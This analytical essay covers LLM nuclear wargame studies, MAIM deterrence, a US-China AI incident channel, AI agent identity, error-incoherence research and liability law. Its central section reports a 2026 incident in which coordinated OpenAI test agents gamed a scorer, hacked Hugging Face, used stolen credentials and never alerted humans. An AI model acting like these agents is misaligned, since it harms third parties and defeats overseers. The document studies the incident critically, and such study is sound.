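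In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The two sides moved simultaneously. On every turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Threats mostly failed, as the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a count that includes alerts and attacks as well as threats. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it won 75% of games with a deadline, often by escalating sharply near the end. Rival models that had seen this restraint predicted more of it. On what proved to be the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. This looks like the state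 that is worse off if it waits, although Payne notes that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario.

The games forecast states' behavior badly when checked against the best-known facts. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games (between 64% and 86%), whereas no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. No model made even a minimal concession, but in the Cuban missile crisis both leaders did. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne himself says that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

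*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with groups of American MBA students who had played countries and organisations in four simulated crises, choosing from menus of three to six actions. The models received the same briefings and menus. In the first round, they made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of cases. In the second, after events had moved on, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Random choices from menus of that size would match the students' 17% to 33% of the time, so the models' second-round choices were little help in predicting what the students did. It is also uncertain how well students' choices predict those of governments.

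The answer also depends on which model plays and how the researchers describe the crisis. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated the dispute over Greenland with eight models in the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. The share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the prompt stressed possible American coercion, but was 10.9% when it stressed international law and self-determination. Across conditions in the English-language games, the most aggressive model escalated nearly four times as often as the mildest.

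The Greenland study has a serious flaw in its data. Of 3,615 archived games, Adl and Williams classify 1,160 as mock runs from a test program rather than real calls to a model, including 317 in the English sample on which they base their main results. They could not classify any Danish or Chinese game as real. They also did not have people play the same game. They say their estimates describe how a model behaves when given a role prompt, not how a state behaves, which is the right way to read all these studies.

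Even the language of the prompt may matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same history of escalation and asks for one final decision, varying only the language. A government would not want its forecast of a rival to depend on the language of the prompt. The simulations can still suggest possibilities worth checking, such as a cautious state turning aggressive as a deadline approaches. They may also become more relevant if leaders start asking language models for advice in a crisis, though they would then be evidence about how the models advise.

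### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence between states over AI relies heavily on this kind of forecasting. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if a rival were building an AI system that was powerful enough to dominate a state, or that might escape control, the state would threaten to sabotage the project. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The threatened sabotage ranges from covert interference with training, through cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres.

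For the threat to deter, each state must be able to do several things:

- **See:** It can tell how close its rival is to a dominant system, which facilities matter, and whether a failure in its own data centre is sabotage or an ordinary fault.
- **Decide:** It can settle on a point beyond which it will act, communicate that point, and stick to it when ministers change or the evidence is ambiguous.
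- **Control:** It can make its own AI companies stop, keep its agencies from attacking too early or too hard, and prevent its AI systems from starting an attack by themselves.

The first assumption has attracted the most criticism. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, but a rival may improve its training methods without building anything they could detect. A state may then attack a harmless project because it overestimates its rival's progress, or act too late because it underestimates it.

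In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction in which rivals answer a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. Because the sabotage is preventive, a state must strike first, on the basis of an estimate, at a rival that has not attacked anyone, whereas a nuclear power promises to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. According to the Longterm Wiki, critics at RAND and two other institutes worry about observation, unclear red lines, escalation and the weakness of the nuclear analogy.

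Suppose a state would lose only 5 if covert sabotage ruined its training run, and would still gain 10 if its project succeeded. It will hold back only if it thinks the sabotage is more than 67% likely to work. Missile strikes on its data centres would do far more damage, but a rival that launched them would risk war with a nuclear power, so the threat is harder to believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

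Waiting may also hurt both sides. A state that expects to lose the race if it stops is in Sadat's position, and so is a rival that expects to fall permanently behind unless it attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They restate the claim that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and argue that the right stabilising measures could turn those threats into a system of deterrence. The measures in the original proposal include clear communication about escalation, data centres far from cities, and some transparency about what happens inside them. According to the Longterm Wiki, other defenders say that MAIM describes the current situation and could support later agreements on verification.

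This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that governments could choose not to sabotage each other. If sabotage will happen whatever theorists recommend, it is better to have rules for it. But the reply supports only the prediction that states will be tempted to sabotage each other, while the critics doubt that this temptation will make any state stop its own programme. Rivals have long spied on and sabotaged each other, and few of the targets gave up the targeted programme.

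MAIM would need only a rough ordering of each government's preferences if a bid for dominance were nearly certain to be noticed in time and successfully sabotaged. The bid would then waste a great deal of money, which a government could easily be predicted to avoid. Transparency inside data centres would make detection and successful sabotage more likely, so it is the most valuable of the proposed measures. It is also the one that rivals have most reason to refuse, because an inspector who can see how close a project is to success may also see how it works. Without it, MAIM depends on what each government believes about the other's progress and resolve, and on small differences between probabilities that nobody has shown they can estimate.

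The assumption about control is doubtful for a different reason. In nuclear states, very few people can decide to launch, but several competing private companies build the leading American AI systems. A president who decided to respect a rival's red line would have to find out what each company was doing and make all of them stop. By the same calculation as for the three agencies, if four companies would each respect the line with an independent probability of 0.9, the probability that all four would is only about 0.66.

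### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to stop or slow any project. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They describe much the same arrangement, though the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one refers to AI.

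At first, the White House did not specify when the US-China channel for AI incidents would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

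Such a channel could correct the specific mistake of treating an accident as an act of policy. That mistake was easy to make in Payne's simulation, where the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one at random moments, and only that player knew it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. In the real world, an American AI agent that broke into a Chinese server might look just like the first step of a sabotage campaign. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo names unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely reason for a call.

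A warning over the channel would not prove that an attack was accidental, since a government that had ordered it would also call it an accident. But the government sending the warning could also offer logs, shut the agent down and help repair the damage, all of which would be awkward for a government that wanted the attack to succeed. The receiving government would then not have to predict its rival's intentions from the break-in alone. The channel helps much less with MAIM's other requirements. It does not show either side the other's progress towards a dominant system, which each still has strong reason to keep secret. The exchange on testing might reveal a little more if the two sides discuss their results as well as their methods.

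For the channel to work even for accidents, each government must know what has happened inside its own companies. Triolo told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. OpenAI was slow to discover and to report its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. If the server had been in China, an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report for weeks, and might well have denied in good faith that any American system was involved.

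## Whether many instances of an AI model act as one agent

An official who knew that an American AI system had broken into a foreign server would still have to tell the developer what to stop. The developer could end the run that did the damage, end every run of the same model, or retrain the model. Which of these would help depends on what was acting. This problem rarely arises with a human burglar, because imprisoning the person confines their body, memory and habits together. The equivalents can be separated in an AI system, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, give each a different task, and have any of them play a different character.

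Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) raises the same difficulty about AI systems that scheme or protect their goals. Saying that an AI schemes implies that some particular thing is scheming, and our idea of what that thing is comes from people. The title refers to Pando, an aspen grove in Utah with about 47,000 trunks that are all one clone, so it can correctly be counted as 47,000 trees or as one, depending on whether one counts trunks or genetic individuals.

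### Five candidates

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context. It is only one of the things people might mean by "the AI".

| Candidate | What persists | What the developer can correct | What an observer can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | the same numbers in every copy, until the next training | the tendencies of all copies, by retraining | how often copies do something, over many runs |
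| Instance | one conversation or task | this run, by instructing or stopping it | its next steps, given what it has read so far |
| Character | values and manner, across conversations | the character, through training and standing instructions | conduct in new situations, while the model stays in character |
| Instance with tools and memory | notes, files and permissions, across conversations | memory and permissions, without retraining | what it is able to do, and which projects it will resume |
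| Group of instances | messages, roles and shared files, as members come and go | the means of communication, or particular members | its broad aim, while the members keep cooperating |

The **weights**, the numbers that training produces, are a poor choice of agent to predict, though they are the obvious thing to correct. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which is tied to the memory of a conversation and not to the model or the hardware. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), he rejects the model because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts for any single description to fit. The last reason matters most for prediction. The same weights can produce a patient tutor for one user and a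 swaggering pirate for another, and no one set of beliefs and desires predicts both.

Hardware is also a poor basis for deciding what counts as one agent. According to Beckmann and Butlin, data centres in New York, Texas and California may process successive steps of one conversation, while each chip also works on many others.

The remaining candidate is the single conversation, or **instance**. When a service switches models halfway through a conversation, Chalmers counts one interlocutor, while Beckmann and Butlin count two. A regulator who wants to fix whatever gave a user dangerous advice should probably side with Beckmann and Butlin, since retraining the first model doesn't change the second.

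The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a lasting mind exists even within one conversation with a model. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, running through all its weights once for each. On Birch's view, only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one run to the next, which is too little to make a lasting mind, so the character we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores internal vectors for every token it has processed and uses them at each later step. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the 101st token has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier steps, each carrying 128 numbers.

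This reply shows that the connections are rich, but not that they go beyond what Birch allowed. The model computes the stored vectors from the transcript and the weights, so a developer who deleted the vectors could recompute them. This helps oversight, because anyone with the weights and a complete transcript, including any instructions the developer added, can restart an instance from any point and see what it does next.

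The same **character** can persist across many conversations. Developers train a model to behave as a particular assistant, and much of its behaviour is easiest to predict by asking what that assistant would do. Beckmann and Butlin describe research that found directions in a model's internal activity corresponding to character traits. In some experiments, training a model to write insecure code made it behave like an "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Training meant to correct one bad habit may therefore also improve or worsen the model's behaviour in other situations.

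Beckmann and Butlin therefore take two further views seriously. One is that a mind is a stretch of a single conversation in which the model is in a given character, and the other is that it is all the stretches in that character across the model's conversations. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), on how people recognise an AI character without identifying the same individual again, notes that both views require characters to be distinct and stable inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for this preliminary.

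By "AI agent", people usually mean an **instance with tools and memory**. It can use saved notes to continue a project from one conversation to the next, so two copies with the same weights may diverge as their notes accumulate. A developer can inspect or delete the notes, or remove a tool, without changing the weights. But if the notes contain a bad plan, retraining the model may not remove it.

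Models don't have a settled view of which of these they are. *The Artificial Self* argues that the one they identify with affects what they do. A model that identified with its weights might resist retraining, whereas one that identified with a character might want its conversations to end up in its successor's training data. The paper's experiments suggest that telling a model which of these it is can change its behavior as much as giving it a different goal. They also suggest that models generally prefer coherent identities, but *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* reran the experiment with self-contradictory descriptions and found that an identity doesn't have to be coherent to be stable. An overseer therefore can't predict which identity a model will adopt just from which ones are coherent.

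Beckmann and Butlin mention a proposal that we count language models differently in different contexts. This seems right for governance, because a developer has to change the weights to correct a tendency but has to stop a particular instance to end a break-in that is under way. *The Artificial Self* also considers whether many instances might see themselves as one collective and sacrifice individual members, as a hive sacrifices bees, and something similar happened in July 2026.

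### How the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 came to share a message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI later let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises studying how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of two models. About 95% ran an internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

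The agents shared an aim. A fault in the test had made many of their tasks impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They soon had the right answers, but they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check, and any agent could have got full marks by submitting its answer. Instead, the group spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

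They also developed a division of labour. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer became the chief coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of the 30 agents the investigators sampled, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents led the attack itself and assigned participants to what they called "lanes".

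Agents tried to avoid spoiling each other's work by naming an owner for shared files and posting HOLD or VETO when they wanted others to wait. In one case, a file had disappeared and its owner had gone silent. A teammate with a copy looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed. The owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Agents also complained that others had ignored their holds.

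Some agents gave up their own runs to help the group learn about the scorer. Certain experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task, so coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, and after the others pressured it, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment deleted its own version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

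Refusals were rare, although many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and some questioned whether it was ethical. The investigators describe one agent that concluded the attack was malicious and did not take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after a fourth vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

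### How far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, many of them millions of tokens long, and could read only a small part themselves. They gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These copies made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that the copies' summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were, and cannot rule out that the model lied to them.

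The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the activity on the board, although about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked as small tests. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

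We should therefore trust the counts of messages and participants more than stories about what a particular agent was thinking. The coordination may also have achieved less than its volume suggests. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and the investigators find it hard to tell how much of the joint work helped and how much was a distraction.

### Whether the group was an agent

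The group comes close to meeting List's three conditions. Its shared files and reports served as its beliefs, and newcomers relied on them much as a purchasing manager relies on the company's sales forecast. Its goal was to find a general method for passing the test, and it switched approaches when a better one appeared. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to access private data on Hugging Face, hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in.

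The intentional stance also works quite well here. Suppose an observer knew only that the board wanted passing scores and that it believed the scorer checked methods. The observer could have predicted that the group would look for information about the scorer and would not simply hand in its answers. An observer who knew how the scorer really worked, and assumed the agents knew too, would have got both predictions wrong.

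But the rival explanation, that similar agents with similar incentives behaved similarly, accounts for most of this. The agents mostly had the same weights, faced the same kind of task and had read the same paper, so each could have arrived separately at the belief and goal we ascribe to the group. The investigators' analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour supports this reading. It found several motives for most agents:

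| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the collective | 21 |

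The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. Taken at face value, they suggest that most of the 100 would have wanted to join even without orders or loyalty to the group.

Similar incentives can't fully explain the agents' behavior. People who run to the same shelter in a storm don't assign each other places or stay out in the rain to gather information for the others. Some agents set up experiments whose results they could never see, because their own runs would end first. The rival reading can explain most such cases if we add that training made the agents ready to help, so they followed requests from their peers. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. The sacrifices were also smaller than they sound, because many volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their own chances.

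With that addition, the attack looks like very large-scale joint action. We can explain it through what the members wanted, believed and had learned to do, so it gives little support to List's argument that some groups are indispensable to explanation. The chief coordinator and the agents working on its assignments are a better candidate for a group agent than the whole board, since they had a plan and a procedure for changing it.

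The group also lacked two of Pettit's five elements, an authorised voice and a capacity for commitment. No agent could speak for the board. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. A signature proves who sent a message, but it doesn't commit anyone else. If OpenAI had offered the group a deal, such as passing scores in return for leaving Hugging Face alone, no agent could have accepted it on behalf of the others.

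The causal test described earlier requires the single-agent model to stay accurate after an intervention. Something close to an intervention happened early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had ended their runs. If the group had been a well-organised agent, we'd expect others to take over the vacant roles, but the attack faded. However, the group had also lost much of its workforce and had learned little about the scorer from the attack, so a perfectly unified agent might have given up too. A cleaner test would have removed only the coordinators. The board remained, and later agents found it and adopted the practice of signing messages.

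### Why tests of one instance may miss the group

Developers usually test a model by running single instances. The attack shows two ways this approach can fail even if the tests are accurate.

One unusual instance may be enough to start a group. Suppose each instance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a message board. In a test of 1,000 instances, the chance of seeing this at least once is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. If the developer then launches 20,000 instances, the chance that at least one does it is about 86%. A developer could therefore run a large test and see no message board, even though one is likely to appear after launch.

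Testing an instance alone also gives little evidence of how it would respond to hundreds of peers. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it quickly. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned about this in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), seven months before the attack. They argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent is generally intelligent. In their example, one agent collects a company's filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses the trend, and a fourth assigns the work and writes a report that none of them could have produced alone.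 They add that knowledge of the individual agents may not be enough to predict harmful collective behaviour. For examples, they cite the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks, which discusses agents that collude and agents that fail to coordinate.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that overseers watch for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. These signs would have made the Hugging Face group conspicuous. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time, partly because a lone agent cannot end its run and then read the result.

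But these signs show what a group can do, and a group can be very capable without being an agent. Tomašev and colleagues make this distinction when they compare some networks of agents to corporations and others to financial markets. Trading in a market produces prices that no single trader could work out, but the market has no plan that an overseer could discover or deter. An overseer who sees these signs has good reason to investigate, and should then ask whether the agents share a plan. Closing one route will stop a market-like process more reliably than it will stop a group that can look for another route.

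A group of agents can behave better than its members would alone. The agent that was going to email the dataset's owner might have done so if it had been working alone, but a peer stopped it. A developer who tested only that agent would have overestimated how dangerous the group was at this step.

### Errors that serve no goal

Everything so far assumes that when a model does something wrong, it is at least trying to achieve something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how often that is true. They ran models many times on the same task and divided the errors into two parts:

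error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. Suppose three agents each have to pay a supplier €100:

| Payments | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always €110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
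| €90 or €110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| €100 or €120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

An auditor can predict the first agent's next payment exactly by assuming that its goal is to overpay the supplier. Assuming such a goal doesn't help the auditor predict the payments of the second agent, whose errors are just as large.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They ran most questions at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of amounts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance.

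Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared runs on the same question. Those with longer reasoning were clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by incoherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as more incoherent. This result is suggestive, but the survey measured only people's impressions.

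They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If that is right, an overseer who looks for the goal behind a model's misbehavior will often be looking for one that doesn't exist. It would be more useful to limit the damage that any one run can do.

There are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. The models tested also date from 2025, and their tasks had fixed right answers. In the Hugging Face attack, agents kept to one aim for days while trying many different means. Someone who scored only their methods would have found a great deal of variance, even though the aim stayed the same.

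Combining answers from many copies of a model can also make errors more coherent. Suppose a model's answers have a bias² of 10 and a variance of 90, so that variance, the incoherent part, makes up 90% of the error. If ten copies work separately and the developer averages their answers, the variance falls to 9 and the bias² stays at 10. The total error drops from 100 to 19, and the incoherent share falls to 47%. With 100 copies, that share is about 8%. Hägele and colleagues found a similar effect when they combined several answers from one model.

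The board's agents did something comparable by criticising one another. When one of them announced that their working environments restarted on a schedule, others soon showed that its prediction had failed. But the group kept acting on the belief that the scorer would check their methods. A likely reason is that the agents shared this mistake, since they had mostly the same weights and the same paper to read. Discussion among copies is better at removing the errors of one run than errors that all of them make. If a model has a slight tendency towards a wrong goal, a large group of its copies may therefore pursue that goal more consistently than any one copy would.

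### What shared weights make easier

Shared weights also give overseers an advantage that regulators of companies lack. Because the copies have the same tendencies, an evaluator can sample some of them to learn about others that are not yet running. If 1,000 runs in a given situation produce no instance of some behaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate in that situation is below about 0.3%. If a sample reveals a bad tendency, the developer can retrain the model and every new copy will have the correction, whereas a ferry company would take much longer to retrain all its officers.

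The advantage depends on the copies being alike in the relevant respects. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that two instances can have the same weights without sharing a reward, and vice versa. For example, a developer could give two copies different parts of a mathematical problem and reward both for the combined result, which would train them to help each other. So an evaluator trying to predict whether copies will cooperate should ask how the developer rewarded them, as well as whether they have the same weights. Different weights do not rule out cooperation, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined a group made up mostly of instances of another model.

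Correlation also creates risks. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one model may have fewer conflicts with one another, so they can cooperate more easily on bad projects as well as good ones. A developer that uses one copy to monitor another should not treat the two as independent safeguards, since both may miss the same problem.

The best use of sampling may be to test instances inside a group instead of alone. An evaluator could take the transcript of an agent that joined the Hugging Face attack, cut it off just before the agent decided to join, and let 1,000 fresh copies continue from there. The evaluator could then change one detail at a time, telling some copies that their peers had refused and others that their task was impossible and would not count against them. If far fewer copies joined in one of these conditions, the developer would learn what makes members go along. This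 method holds the rest of the group fixed, so it can't show how other agents would react to a refusal. Testing that would require rerunning the whole group, which is expensive when it has 1,200 members working for days.

Some of the agents that considered raising the alarm saw no easy way to do it. Rerunning the agents with a reporting channel could show whether it would have changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues could not try this because they had the transcripts but not the internal model that most of the agents ran on. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use that model either.

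## Who answers when several AI systems cause harm together

About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which then had to deal with stolen credentials and a potentially expensive clean-up. OpenAI had launched the agents and could afford to pay, but nobody there had told them to attack. The agents themselves can't be sued, because an AI agent is not a legal person.

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares the agents with an employee. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be vicariously liable, however carefully it had hired, trained and instructed that person. An AI agent is not an employee and has no legal duties to breach, so it commits no legal wrong that could be attributed to OpenAI. The main US hacking statute doesn't solve this problem, because it covers those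 who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and its drafters had people in mind. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove negligence, meaning that OpenAI or its staff failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage.

Weil thinks Hugging Face would have difficulty proving that OpenAI was negligent. Its best argument is that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it reduced the models' safeguards for the test. But developers learn something useful by testing less restricted models. OpenAI had also isolated the test environment and trained its models to follow a specification that forbids such attacks. OpenAI holds most of the evidence, and nobody has settled what reasonable care requires when even developers cannot verify that a model is safe.

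He was writing within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and a claimant would have more to cite now. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegations that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it is a poor defence to negligence, because a careful company guards against problems its whole industry knows about. The law professor Ryan Calo adds in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that the next defendant won't be able to say, as OpenAI can, that nothing like this had happened before.

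California's suit alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition, so it won't settle whether a negligence claim would succeed. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the risky practices. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The penalty would be $2,500 if the court treated the attack as one violation, or $1.75 million if it counted one for each of the 700 agents. Either sum would be negligible for OpenAI, and neither would go to Hugging Face, whose chief executive said in July that the company did not plan to sue for the time being.

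### Blaming the software

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company sued over harm from an AI system it developed, modified or used may not argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The California statute stops a defendant from blaming its AI system for a harm, but the defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault. OpenAI, for example, could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected its models to act as they did. If several companies' agents cause harm together, each company can still blame the others.

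A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after the journey. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

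The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care that the information on its website was accurate. It did not treat the chatbot as an employee whose carelessness counted as the airline's. The failure was easy to show, since the correct policy was on another page of the same site. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also involved one chatbot, one company and a customer who had relied on what the company told him, whereas Hugging Face had no such dealings with OpenAI's agents.

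### Five ways to make somebody pay

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several alternatives to negligence. The table compares what each would require of a victim.

| Option | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | whoever was careless | carelessness that caused the harm | a careful company pays nothing, and the defendant holds the evidence |
| Product liability | the manufacturer | a defect that caused the harm | it may not cover internal tests or business victims |
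| Vicarious liability | whoever deployed the agent | conduct that would be wrongful in a human, in pursuit of the assigned task | it leaves out an agent that pursues a goal of its own |
| Strict liability with insurance | the developer or operator, and its insurer | that the system caused the harm | the worst disasters exceed any insurance |
| Legal personhood | the AI system, from its own assets | that the system breached a duty | the system may own almost nothing |

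The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, would make negligence easier to prove. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, so a prosecutor would only need to argue that its safeguards were not reasonable. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage. Read literally, this would require a court to decide whether software was reckless, the kind of question most liability rules are designed to avoid.

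**Product liability** requires no proof of carelessness. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A patient injured by a medical AI model must show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the injury. If the model's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the patient shows that it is likely. When several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them.

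Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive even if everything had happened in Europe, because only natural persons can. A manufacturer is also not liable for a product that it has neither put on the market nor put into service, and most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. Even when a product has been released, the manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though EU countries may exclude this defence.

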